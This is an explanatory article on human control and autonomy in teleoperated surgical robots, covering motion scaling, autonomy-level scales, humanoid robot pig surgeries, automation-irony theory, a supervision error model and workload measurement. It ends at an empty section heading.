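# Human control and autonomy in teleoperated medical robots: workload, error and the limits of operator skill

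## How a teleoperated medical robot divides the work

A teleoperated medical robot reproduces inside a patient's body the movements a clinician makes with hand controllers. The clinician, usually a surgeon, sits at a console in the operating room or, less often, far away. Hospitals use these robots mainly for keyhole surgery, in which a camera and slender instruments enter through small cuts. Typical operations remove the gallbladder, womb or prostate. The best-known system is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. According to *Technical review of the da Vinci surgical telemanipulator* (Freschi, Ferrari and colleagues, 2012), it began as a US Army project to let surgeons operate on wounded soldiers from a safe place.

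A teleoperated medical robot is less independent than its name suggests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, writes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that these machines are not robots in the strict sense, since they can operate on a patient only while a person controls them directly. The person at the console makes the decisions and has many of the chances to make a mistake. Some researchers and companies want the machine to take over part of the control under a clinician's supervision. Judging that proposal requires knowing fairly exactly what the machine already does.

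### One movement, from hand to tip

A surgeon using the da Vinci looks into a viewer in the console's hood, with the thumb and index finger of each hand strapped into a small gripper handle. At a motion scale of 3 to 1, the surgeon moves one hand three centimetres to the left to push a fold of tissue one centimetre to the left.

Sensors in the handle's joints measure the surgeon's hand movement, and a computer converts it into movement of the instrument. Freschi and colleagues explain that the computer takes the hand's movement relative to the display and repeats it relative to the camera, so moving the hand left moves the instrument left on the screen, whichever way the camera points. When surgeons hold keyhole instruments themselves, by contrast, the instrument pivots where it passes through the skin, so its tip moves in the opposite direction to the hand.

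The computer then divides the distance by the scale, so at 3 to 1 a 3 cm hand movement moves the instrument tip 1 cm. It leaves angles alone, so turning the wrist 30 degrees turns the instrument's jaws 30 degrees. Scaling reduces reach, since moving the tip 10 cm now takes 30 cm of hand travel. When the hands run out of room, the surgeon presses a clutch pedal that uncouples the handles from the instruments, moves the hands back to the middle and continues. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) used a lower scale of 2.5 to 1 so that trainees could reach the whole task area without the clutch. For joining lymph nodes to tiny veins, *Robot-Assisted Lymph Node-to-Vein Anastomosis* recommends 10 to 1 for vessels under half a millimetre and 7 to 1 for larger ones. It notes that the higher ratio adds elbow movement where finger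 and hand movements had been enough.

A surgeon's tremor also averages about 182 micrometres, according to the review *Microsurgery Robots*, while some microsurgery needs an accuracy of 25 micrometres. Most systems therefore include a low-pass filter, which lets slow movements through and removes fast ones. The da Vinci's filter removes tremor above 6 cycles per second, according to *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues*. Some designers fit the filter to the surgeon. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* presents a robot for operations inside the eye. Each surgeon first practises on a simulator, and the software sets its thresholds from that surgeon's tremor.

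Scaling also shrinks tremor. Dividing by the scale, a tremor of 182 micrometres at the hand becomes about 61 at the tip at 3 to 1, and 26 at 7 to 1. This probably explains the results of *Surgical robotics* (Prasad, Prasad and colleagues, 2004), in which fifteen people without surgical experience tried to puncture the centres of microscopic targets with a fine needle. With the tremor filter alone, at a scale of 1 to 1, the robot gave no significant gain in accuracy over handheld keyhole instruments, but at 2.5 to 1 and 7 to 1 the gain was large. Because the participants were novices doing a single artificial task, the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how much an experienced surgeon would gain.

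Neither step corrects a mistake. A filter responds to how fast a movement oscillates, so it doesn't alter a slow, deliberate cut in the wrong place.

A robotic arm at the bedside carries out the surgeon's command. It pivots the instrument about a fixed point at the skin, which limits strain on the incision, and bends a small wrist near the tip, moving the tissue one centimetre to the left. The endoscope, a camera on a rod, captures the movement through two optical channels 6 mm apart and sends one image to each of the surgeon's eyes. The surgeon can therefore see depth as well as position and correct the next movement.

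For most of the da Vinci's history, surgeons had only visual feedback and judged how hard they were pulling from the way tissue stretched on the screen. The da Vinci 5, which reached the US market in 2024, keeps the core features of its predecessor and adds instruments that let the surgeon feel force, according to Benson and Burstein in *Device Name*. After a year of chest operations with the new instruments, *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* reported average forces about 20% lower when surgeons set the feedback to medium or high. This is an association seen in routine cases, so the feedback may not have caused the reduction. The surgeon still decides how much force to apply.

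### Who does what

An international technical report on medical equipment divides autonomy into four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. In a console robot, the operator and the machine share these functions unevenly.

| Function | Surgeon | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Plans the operation, recognises the anatomy, thinks of ways to proceed | None |
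| Select an option | Decides where and when to cut, clip or stitch | None |
| Execute it | Steers every movement and chooses speed and force | Converts, scales and filters the movement; keeps the pivot at the skin |
| Monitor the result | Watches for bleeding, strained tissue, an unexpected vessel, a failing instrument | Deactivates the arms when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer |

Engineers call this having a human in the loop, which means the machine acts only when a person commands or approves the action. The robot's part of the work involves no information about the patient, so if the surgeon mistakes an artery for a duct, the robot reproduces the cut as accurately as it would a correct one.

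Staff at the operating table, away from the console, do some of the work. They choose where the instruments enter the body, and the outer parts of the robot's arms can collide if these entry points are only 4 to 5 cm apart. An assistant also swaps instruments and, in many operations, holds tissue aside.

Other teleoperated robots divide the work in much the same way. The CorPath GRX lets a cardiologist steer catheters, thin tubes inside blood vessels, with a joystick from a remote workstation. Bronchoscopy robots such as the Monarch let a doctor guide a flexible tube into the lungs with a handheld controller. Eye-surgery robots, like the one with the personal tremor filter, scale down the surgeon's movements for work inside the eye.

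### Levels of autonomy

In teleoperation, the person controls every movement. In shared control, the clinician and the robot shape the same movement simultaneously. One tool for this is the virtual fixture, a software limit or guide that resists or redirects the clinician's hand, for instance away from an artery. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a clinician watches and can stop or correct it. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental robots of both kinds, some that steady and constrain a drill while the dentist holds it, and others that prepare the bone on their own from a plan while the dentist supervises.

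Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, arranged these ways of dividing the work on a scale from 0 to 5, based on the levels used for self-driving cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted the scale. They screened 37,981 records in FDA databases, identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, and graded each by the highest level it could reach.

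| Level | What it means for Yang and colleagues | Their example | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's command | A teleoperated robot, with or without motion scaling | Outside the count |
| 1, robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control; the robot guides or supports | A surgical robot with virtual fixtures | 42 (86%) |
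| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a specific task; the robot performs it | Stitching along a line that the surgeon indicates | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes strategies; the person selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon | 0 |
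| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A "robotic surgeon" that performs an entire operation | 0 |

The main change for the surgeon's hands comes between levels 1 and 2, where control goes from continuous to discrete. From level 2 up, the surgeon starts the robot, watches it and intervenes if necessary. The AquaBeam, which Lee and colleagues place at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map. The TSolution One, at level 3, drafts a plan from the patient's anatomy and mills the bone for a new joint while the surgeon watches. Of the other two level 3 robots, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles.

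Yang and colleagues rate the da Vinci console at autonomy level 0, while Lee and colleagues rate it at level 1. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at 0 because the robot's output represents the surgeon's desired motion, which they hold is true even with motion scaling. Lee and colleagues reserve 0 for operations without any robotic equipment, so any robotic system is at least level 1. Their level 1 covers both passive support, such as teleoperation and tremor filtering, and active guidance, such as limits on where the hand can go. Yang and colleagues' older scale puts passive support at 0 and active guidance at 1.

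*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, uses the 2017 scale and finds most commercial platforms at level 0; the 86% at level 1 describes much the same machines. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, presents Yang's levels as the field's main reference and then gives Lee's percentages as a mapping of them. The 86% figure does not show that 86% of cleared robots guide the surgeon's hand, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

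The labels are inconsistent at the higher levels too. *Surgery 4.0*, also from August 2026, puts bone-milling robots and cornea-reshaping lasers at level 4 because they execute a programmed sequence on tissue under supervision. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3 if a surgeon approves its plan, and reserve level 4 for machines that select the best plan themselves and can finish without help. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* uses "supervised autonomy" only for level 3, though Yang's stitching robot, at level 2, already works under supervision.

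Grading robots by their highest capability can also give the same score to robots that divide the work differently. The CorPath GRX, a catheter robot, scores 2 because it offers a set of automated movements, yet a doctor controls it with a joystick. The TMINI, a handheld bone tool that corrects for the surgeon's hand movement, also scores 2, although by the usual definition the surgeon and tool share one movement. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the robot executes, what the software recommends, how far the work proceeds without input and who keeps authority, because a single score cannot convey all four for a robot like the CorPath GRX.

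Designers can also split the functions deliberately. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) proposes an assistant that works at autonomy levels 2 to 3. The assistant suggests low-level movements, tracks the state of the tissue and carries out bounded manoeuvres, while the surgeon picks the tasks and can override it at any moment. The proposal explicitly leaves out levels 4 and 5.

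### Humanoid robots, same arrangement

This division of work can stay the same when the machine at the bedside changes. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) reported the first operations on living animals by humanoid robots. The team used a Unitree G1, a commercially available two-legged robot, to remove the gallbladders of two anaesthetised pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the robot throughout from a console with two hand controllers, a foot pedal and a headset that showed the endoscope's picture in 3D.

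The robot linked the surgeon's hand to the instrument tip in the usual way, but less reliably. It used custom mounts to hold wristed instruments made for human hands. It had no mechanical pivot, so software calculated where each robot wrist had to be for the instrument to turn about its entry point. The robot's head camera located the entry points from printed markers, but the pigs' breathing and a slow drift of the robot's base kept shifting the points relative to the robot. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second.

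In bench tests, the robot lagged the surgeon's hand by about 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 that earlier research treats as desirable. The tip stayed within about 1.3 mm of a straight line but strayed by about 10 mm on circles 80 mm across, compared with roughly 1 mm for clinical robots. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the error to measuring the instruments' geometry by hand.

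Both operations succeeded without a switch to conventional surgery. Active console time fell from 56 minutes in the first to 32 in the second, possibly because of practice or differences between the pigs. During the second operation, there was a minor bile spill and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. Because no clip applier fitted the robot, the team clipped the duct and closed the artery by conventional keyhole technique. A human assistant also handled the camera and held back tissue for nearly all of both operations.

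Public accounts were less clear about how the work was divided. The New York Sun headlined Curl's (2026) story *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, although the line below explained that surgeons controlled the robots. The university's announcement, UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, says two humanoids performed the second operation side by side, and ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) repeats this. According to the paper, the second robot assisted only briefly, in the first operation.

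Liang and colleagues also compared the humanoid with a da Vinci Xi and with handheld instruments on a standard exercise in which surgeons move pegs across a board. Thirteen surgeons took an average of 118 seconds with the da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 by hand. The five senior surgeons among them rated the mental demand at 2.0, 5.4 and 8.8 respectively. Participants had only about five minutes to get used to the wristed handheld tools, and the exercise conventionally has a limit of 300 seconds, so the comparison between the two robots is more informative. In the pig operations, users reported that the humanoid's limited reach and strength required frequent repositioning and extra vigilance from the surgeon. Four of them rated its clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5. Ryan Broderick, who operated the robot, told Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, that it felt very similar to commercial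 systems apart from the delay and the recalibration.

Other groups are replacing parts of the system without changing what the surgeon does. *DASH* (2026) describes an adapter that lets humanoids and ordinary robot arms hold da Vinci instruments. The adapter recognises each tool, loads its joint limits and finds its zero position before accepting any command from the hand controllers. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes surgeon's controllers built from general-purpose arms, which its team tested in pigs.

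Michael Yip, an engineer and a senior author of the humanoid study, wants to change how the work is divided, and names an autonomous surgical assistant as one of the group's goals. In a perspective article the same month, summarised in UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now*, he argued that the past year's gains in autonomy for industrial and humanoid robots have not carried over to surgical robots, which still need highly trained physicians to operate them.

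## The argument for moving control to the machine, and the theory on each side

Yip is one of the 33 surgeons and engineers who make the case for more autonomy in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers and companies argue parts of the same case, which comes down to five claims:

1. A console leaves the decisions and the mental load with the operator.
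2. Operators' limits cause a material share of the harm that patients suffer.
3. Help from a machine lowers both the load and the number of errors.
4. A supervising clinician catches the machine's errors.
5. The clinician stays accountable for the result.

Claims 1 and 2 describe a problem, claim 3 is a proposed remedy, and claims 4 and 5 are replies to the concern that the remedy is itself dangerous.

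### Who makes the case

Axel Krieger, a mechanical engineer at Johns Hopkins University whose group trains robots on videos of expert surgeons, told Medical Design Briefs in November 2025 that robots should carry out subtasks while the surgeon supervises. *SUBTA* (2026), a paper about two-armed assembly robots, gives one reason for automating: controlling every motion continuously tires operators and can lead to mistakes in long sessions. In surgery, the console relieves the body, but Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026) conclude in *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* that it moves the burden to the mind. The surgeon works the camera, several instrument arms and the foot pedals alone, and on older systems judges force by eye.

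It is harder to establish how much harm this causes. Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, write that adverse events are often related to the surgeon's skill and experience, so results vary between surgeons. Agarwal and colleagues link up to a third of surgical errors to excessive workload or fatigue. They also call the relationship between surgeons' workload and patients' outcomes "essentially undocumented", so it is unclear how many of those errors harmed patients.

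Advocates also disagree about which human limit matters most. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart, who then ran Intuitive Surgical, emphasise dexterity. They write in the abstract of their article, posted on a robotics blog as SurgRob's *Article intro* (2024), that it often separates good surgeons from great ones. The limits that Penza and colleagues list are mostly matters of judgement, such as combining earlier scans with what the camera shows, noticing unusual anatomy and reacting in time. A robot that stitches perfectly would reduce differences in dexterity but do little to help a surgeon who misreads the anatomy.

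Yang, Kang and colleagues would automate the hardest subtasks first. In mechanical thrombectomy, for example, a doctor threads a catheter through the arteries to the brain and removes the clot that is causing a stroke. They would automate steering through the arteries, which is the hardest part, and leave opening the way into the artery to local staff, who can learn it with modest training. They hope this would bring less experienced doctors closer to the level of experts. In one type of heart-valve repair, success rates improve noticeably after about 50 cases, and outcomes are still improving at 200. They also propose that the robot take over simple jobs, such as suctioning blood, when complications arise, so that the surgeon can concentrate.

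There is also a commercial argument for autonomy. Catheter robots that only copy the doctor's movements have added cost and time without clear benefits for patients, and the team concludes that such robots need some autonomy to justify their price. This helps explain why manufacturers want autonomy, but it isn't evidence that autonomy works.

In all these proposals a clinician makes the final decision. Yang, Kang and colleagues want the system to propose a plan for each subtask, wait for approval, carry out the plan under close supervision and pause if it detects a fault. According to CITRIS's *Goldberg proposes robot-assisted surgery in new paper*, Goldberg's version draws the planned manoeuvre over the live picture for the surgeon to approve. Krieger's robot announces its next action in words, and the surgeon can confirm it or tell the robot to do something else.

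Accountability gets the least argument. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, note that surgeons remain responsible for planning, interpretation and intervention with today's robots. That may not hold for more autonomous ones. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon would be responsible for an autonomous robot's error. The American College of Surgeons warns that liability becomes more complex when nobody supervises in real time.

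### A regulator's list of benefits and risks

Heather Agler is deputy director of the FDA office that covers surgical devices. In slides dated 4 August 2026, Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, listed five potential benefits of autonomy. It may make results more consistent from one operator to the next, reduce errors, extend procedures to places without experts, free clinicians for complex decisions, and lighten mental and physical strain enough to prevent mistakes from fatigue. Agler also listed six risks:

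- The machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.
- The patient may come to harm, for example through uncontrolled bleeding or a wrong dose.
- Users may distrust the machine and reject its help, which loses the benefit.
- The machine may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions.
- Clinicians may defer to the machine over their own judgement even when it is wrong, which is automation bias.
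- Users who interact less with the device may lose track of the patient's condition and be less able to step in.

Automation bias is the only item on either list that Agler calls well documented. Agler says only that autonomy "may" bring the benefits. To reduce the risks to an acceptable level, Agler suggests bench, animal and clinical studies, validation of the algorithms, and human factors testing, which examines how people use a device.

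### Support the surgeon instead

Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, doubt that autonomy should be the goal. They describe a self-steering robot as a loop with three parts: a model of good surgery, sensors that measure what is happening, and a way to turn the difference between the two into the next movement. The loop typically runs 100 to 1,000 times a second, and engineers must define each part with mathematical precision. The team found too little research on all three parts.

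They would rather use the sensors to monitor the surgeon. Eye movements, skin conductance, muscle signals and hand motion can reveal something about a person's skill, effort or intention. A robot could use that information to adapt its guidance to the surgeon, who would continue to operate. They call this "robotic enhanced surgery".

Their strongest evidence against autonomy is that their search of the literature up to March 2021 found no study of how it affects patients' outcomes. But they also found no such study of guidance cues, which are part of what they recommend. In an early experiment, eight novices with adaptive guidance learned faster than eight without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their approach also requires a robot to judge a surgeon's skill in real time, which they acknowledge is an unsolved problem.

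Newer training methods have weakened one of their objections. Krieger's robot learned from recordings of experts, including examples of corrections, so nobody had to write down a formula for good surgery. Khanna and colleagues argue that AI may never replicate surgeons' tacit knowledge. A robot can learn some of it by imitation, but an unexpected finding in the middle of an operation is a harder test than a familiar step.

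The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Battaglia and colleagues define autonomy as removing the surgeon from the loop, whereas Yang, Kang and colleagues want the surgeon to approve and supervise. Their real disagreement is over whether the surgeon's hands should stay on the instruments during the difficult parts of an operation. Psychologists and engineers have studied what happens to people when a machine takes over manual control, mostly in factories and cockpits.

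### Three kinds of mental load

Cognitive load theory starts from working memory, which holds only a few things at once and loses them within about 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. The theory divides the load on it into three kinds, which Agarwal and colleagues apply to robotic surgery:

- Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, such as freeing a tumour from an artery.
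- Extraneous load comes from the conditions around the task. At a console these include the missing sense of touch and the separation from colleagues, who can no longer follow a nod or a pointed finger.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into getting better at the task. It builds the mental patterns that later let a surgeon perform a step with little thought.

A machine that removes extraneous load, for instance by restoring the sense of touch, should help with little downside. Taking over a whole subtask removes intrinsic load, but a surgeon who no longer ties knots also loses the practice that would have made them better at it.

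The machine can also add load. Agarwal and colleagues warn that too many AI alerts cause alarm fatigue. Manfredi and colleagues, who reviewed 60 publications on colonoscopy and surgical robotics, conclude that automation can reduce visual and manual work while increasing supervision, coordination and monitoring. The lowest possible load is not the right target either, because errors rise when load is too high and also when it is so low that the surgeon's attention drifts. Claim 3 therefore depends on which load the machine removes and what the surgeon does with the freed capacity.

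### Four stages that a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task into four stages and lets the designer choose how far to automate each one.

| Stage | What a machine could do in surgery |
|---|---|
| Acquire information | Keep the camera on a chosen instrument |
| Analyse it | Mark the likely arteries and ducts on the screen |
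| Decide | Propose a cutting line |
| Act | Make the cut or place the stitch |

Some of this automation is already on sale. Moon Surgical's Maestro, one of the examples in Agler's slides, recognises instruments in the camera image and moves the camera to keep the chosen one centred.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* argues that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace it. The paper therefore judges a design first by its effects on the person: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action come second.

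Applied to surgery, the model separates two designs that a single autonomy score can treat as the same, and each puts claim 4 at risk for a different reason. If the surgeon decides and the robot acts, the surgeon keeps practising judgement but not manual skill. If the robot proposes where to cut and the surgeon makes the cut, manual skill stays in practice, but the surgeon may start accepting whatever line appears on the screen.

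Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agree with him that models like the four-stage one may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and that researchers should spend less time on constrained artificial tasks. Surgery is a complex real system, so the four stages are safer as a checklist for designers than as a source of predictions.

### The ironies of automation

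The classic warning about supervision, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates surgical consoles. Bainbridge examined process plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated normal running and left a person to watch and take over. An irony here is a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, more bluntly describe it as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

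A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often gets little support in doing them. Automation can also make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

Physical skills then deteriorate without use, especially the fine sense of how much to move and when. An expert who has spent a long time watching may therefore be a beginner again when taking over. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Today's supervising surgeons also learned to operate by hand. Khanna and colleagues raise the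 same worry about deskilling and want surgeons to practise taking over. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator.

Knowledge of the current situation fades as well. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over without that preparation has to act on very little information.

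Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". It creates a conflict between claims 3 and 4. If a robot steers a catheter better than the doctor could, and the purpose is to help inexperienced doctors, the doctor who has to spot the robot's mistakes would have struggled to steer the catheter well. The plan to put a remote specialist in charge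 partly solves this, provided that the specialist stays connected and has followed the case.

Not all of this applies in the operating room. Plants can run for weeks without incident, while a robot's subtask may take minutes, so the half-hour limit matters less to a surgeon who approves one stitch at a time than to one who watches a long, uneventful milling job. A surgeon who has led the operation up to that point also understands its current state. Stopping is sometimes easier too. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a robot can often hold still, though not safely halfway through closing a bleeding artery.

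Bainbridge also reviews evidence that some automation helps. In one set of studies, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but in a simulated cockpit, where they had much more to do, they did better with an autopilot. In another study, computer advice made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. These results favour handing suction over to the machine during a complication more than having a computer constantly advise the operator.

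### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this in an experiment. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have taking over from failed automation after watching a process instead of running it. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, until it failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control participants had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

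The experiment also suggests that the main cause of the problem is the shift from active to passive processing, although loss of skill, complacency and poorer feedback could each produce it too. People understand something better when they work it out themselves than when they receive the answer. A surgeon can therefore watch the screen throughout and still be out of the loop.

One response is to divide a task between person and computer to keep the operator involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes experiments with such intermediate levels of automation. Similarly, the proposed surgical robots would ask for approval at each step. Approving the robot's next clip is more active than watching, but it may be much less active than finding the right place for the clip. The navigation task was also a laboratory exercise with no patient,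 so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect in surgery.

### The error that remains under supervision

Some arithmetic shows how much claim 4 has to deliver. Suppose that a robot proposes an action and the surgeon either accepts it or rejects it and does the step by hand. Four probabilities describe the outcome:

- *e* is the chance that the machine's action is wrong.
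- *c* is the chance that the supervisor rejects a wrong action.
- *a* is the chance that the supervisor accepts a right one.
- *h* is the chance that the supervisor's own replacement is wrong.

A mistake can reach the patient in two ways. The machine may be wrong and the surgeon may let it through, which has probability *e*(1 − *c*). Or the surgeon may reject the machine's action and then make a mistake. The surgeon rejects wrong actions with probability *ec* and right ones, needlessly, with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*), and a share *h* of the replacements goes wrong. The total remaining error is

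R = *e*(1 − *c*) + *h*[*ec* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

Take a machine that is wrong 5% of the time and a surgeon who is wrong 10% of the time. The surgeon rejects 80% of the machine's wrong actions and accepts 95% of its right ones, so *e* = 0.05, *c* = 0.8, *a* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.10. These numbers are illustrative. In 4,000 actions:

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions by the machine | 200 |
| Wrong actions that the surgeon accepts | 40 |
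| Wrong actions that the surgeon rejects | 160 |
| Right actions that the surgeon rejects needlessly | 190 |
| Steps that the surgeon does by hand (160 + 190) | 350 |
| Mistakes in those steps | 35 |
| Mistakes that reach the patient (40 + 35) | 75 |

The pair's error rate is 1.9%, against 5% for the machine alone and 10% for the surgeon alone, because each corrects some of the other's mistakes. This simple example shows the best argument for supervised autonomy, which does not require a perfect machine or a perfect supervisor.

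The surgeon does have to be attentive. In an experiment that STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises, surgeons accepted 76.9% of an AI's correct incision suggestions and 60.6% of its wrong ones. Both kinds of lapse raise the remaining error in the formula. With the other values unchanged, a fall of ten percentage points in *c*, the share of wrong actions the surgeon catches, adds about 0.45 points, and the same fall in *a*, the share of right actions the surgeon accepts, adds 0.95. Needless rejections add more error here because the machine's right actions outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1.

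Most of the risks on Agler's list correspond to a term in the formula. A machine that fails to adapt has a higher *e*, automation bias lowers *c*, distrust lowers *a*, and lost awareness lowers *c* and raises *h*. The formula also captures Bainbridge's point about successful automation. If the machine's error rate falls below about 0.7% while the supervisor stays the same, supervision adds more errors than it prevents, because the surgeon replaces too many good actions with worse ones. At a machine error rate of 0.5%, for example, the supervised error rate is 0.64%.

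The result of 1.9% also rests on several assumptions, and most of the doubtful ones make supervision look better than it may be:

- Every action is either right or wrong, and all mistakes count the same. In practice a loose stitch and a cut artery differ enormously.
- The surgeon can reject a wrong action before it does harm. This is plausible for a plan on a screen. Once the robot is moving, as *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* points out, an error affects the patient immediately.
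- The surgeon performs as well after taking over as when working alone. Bainbridge and the out-of-the-loop experiment both suggest otherwise. If the error rate after a takeover doubled to 20%, the remaining error would rise to 2.75%.
- The supervisor's vigilance stays constant, even after a long run of correct actions.
- The machine and the surgeon find different cases difficult. Scar tissue or unusual anatomy may well defeat both. If the surgeon got 40% of the steps wrong where the machine had already failed, and still 10% elsewhere, the remaining error would be 3.1%.

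## Experiments on operators: workload, precision and delay

According to claim 1, a console leaves the decisions and the mental load with the operator. Researchers have mostly studied this load by comparing the console with laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, which surgeons do with handheld instruments. In both, a person makes the decisions and controls the instruments by hand, so the comparisons can show whether surgeons find one harder than the other, but not how much load would disappear if a machine took over a step.

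### How researchers measure workload

Researchers cannot observe mental capacity directly, so they either ask the surgeon or measure something that changes with it. They usually ask with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA developed through more than 40 laboratory simulations, according to *Quantifying the effects of training in lung transplantation*. After a task, a person rates it on six scales from 0 to 100, then picks, from each of the fifteen possible pairs of scales, the one that mattered more to the task. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

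In this invented example, a surgeon rates the same operation done both ways:

| Scale | Console (rating × weight) | Laparoscopy (rating × weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 × 4 = 280 | 70 × 3 = 210 |
| Physical demand | 20 × 1 = 20 | 80 × 4 = 320 |
| Time pressure | 40 × 2 = 80 | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| Performance (0 is perfect) | 30 × 3 = 90 | 30 × 2 = 60 |
| Effort | 55 × 3 = 165 | 55 × 2 = 110 |
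| Frustration | 35 × 2 = 70 | 35 × 2 = 70 |
| Overall score | 705 ÷ 15 = 47 | 850 ÷ 15 = 57 |

The surgeon found both operations equally demanding mentally, but the overall workload score is ten points lower for the console because it strains the arms and back less. Only the mental demand scale measures mental load, yet studies often report the overall score first.

SURG-TLX, the version for surgery, replaces the last three scales with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. Research teams calculate the total differently. Moore, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Surgeons’ display reduced mental effort and workload*, multiplied each rating, out of 20, by its weight and added the results. They gave the maximum total as 600, but the weights sum to 15, so the maximum is 300. Zamudio, Woodward and colleagues (2023), in *Demands of surgical teams in robotic-assisted surgery*, added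 the six ratings without weights, which gives a maximum of 120. Because the scoring differs, only comparisons within a study are safe.

Surgeons fill in workload questionnaires after the operation, so a single score covers both hours of routine work and perhaps ten difficult minutes. They also know which machine they used, which may bias their ratings.

Giving the surgeon a second task measures workload without relying on memory. For example, the surgeon might press a pedal whenever a tone sounds during the operation. Slow or missed responses suggest that the operation leaves little spare capacity. But the extra task adds to the workload, surgeons can neglect it when they are busy, and it is hard to justify during surgery on a real patient.

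Bodily signals can be measured without questioning the surgeon, but they are harder to interpret. Mental effort tends to make the intervals between heartbeats more even, but so do physical work and stress. Researchers also disagree about what higher variability means. Moore and colleagues treat it as a sign of less effort, while Shugaba, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Should All Minimal Access Surgery Be Robot-Assisted?*, a review of ten studies, treat higher variability during laparoscopy (31.7 milliseconds, against 22.3 with the robot) as a sign of more effort.

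Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, so any difference in brightness between a console's viewer and an operating-room monitor could be mistaken for a difference in effort. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical rhythms. Researchers usually measure the alpha rhythm, at 8 to 13 cycles per second, which weakens as a person pays closer attention. The electrodes also pick up signals from muscles and eye movements, and surgeons use their muscles and move their eyes constantly.

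*Objective assessment of cognitive workload in surgery*, a 2024 review of 67 studies, found that brain signals were the most sensitive measure of workload. Specificity, the ability to respond only to mental load, was just 50% for heart measures and 67% for eye measures, and the review had no figure for brain signals. Thirty of the 67 studies did not define workload. The reviewers found no measure good enough to check the others against, and recommended combining questionnaires with several sensors.

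### The console against laparoscopy

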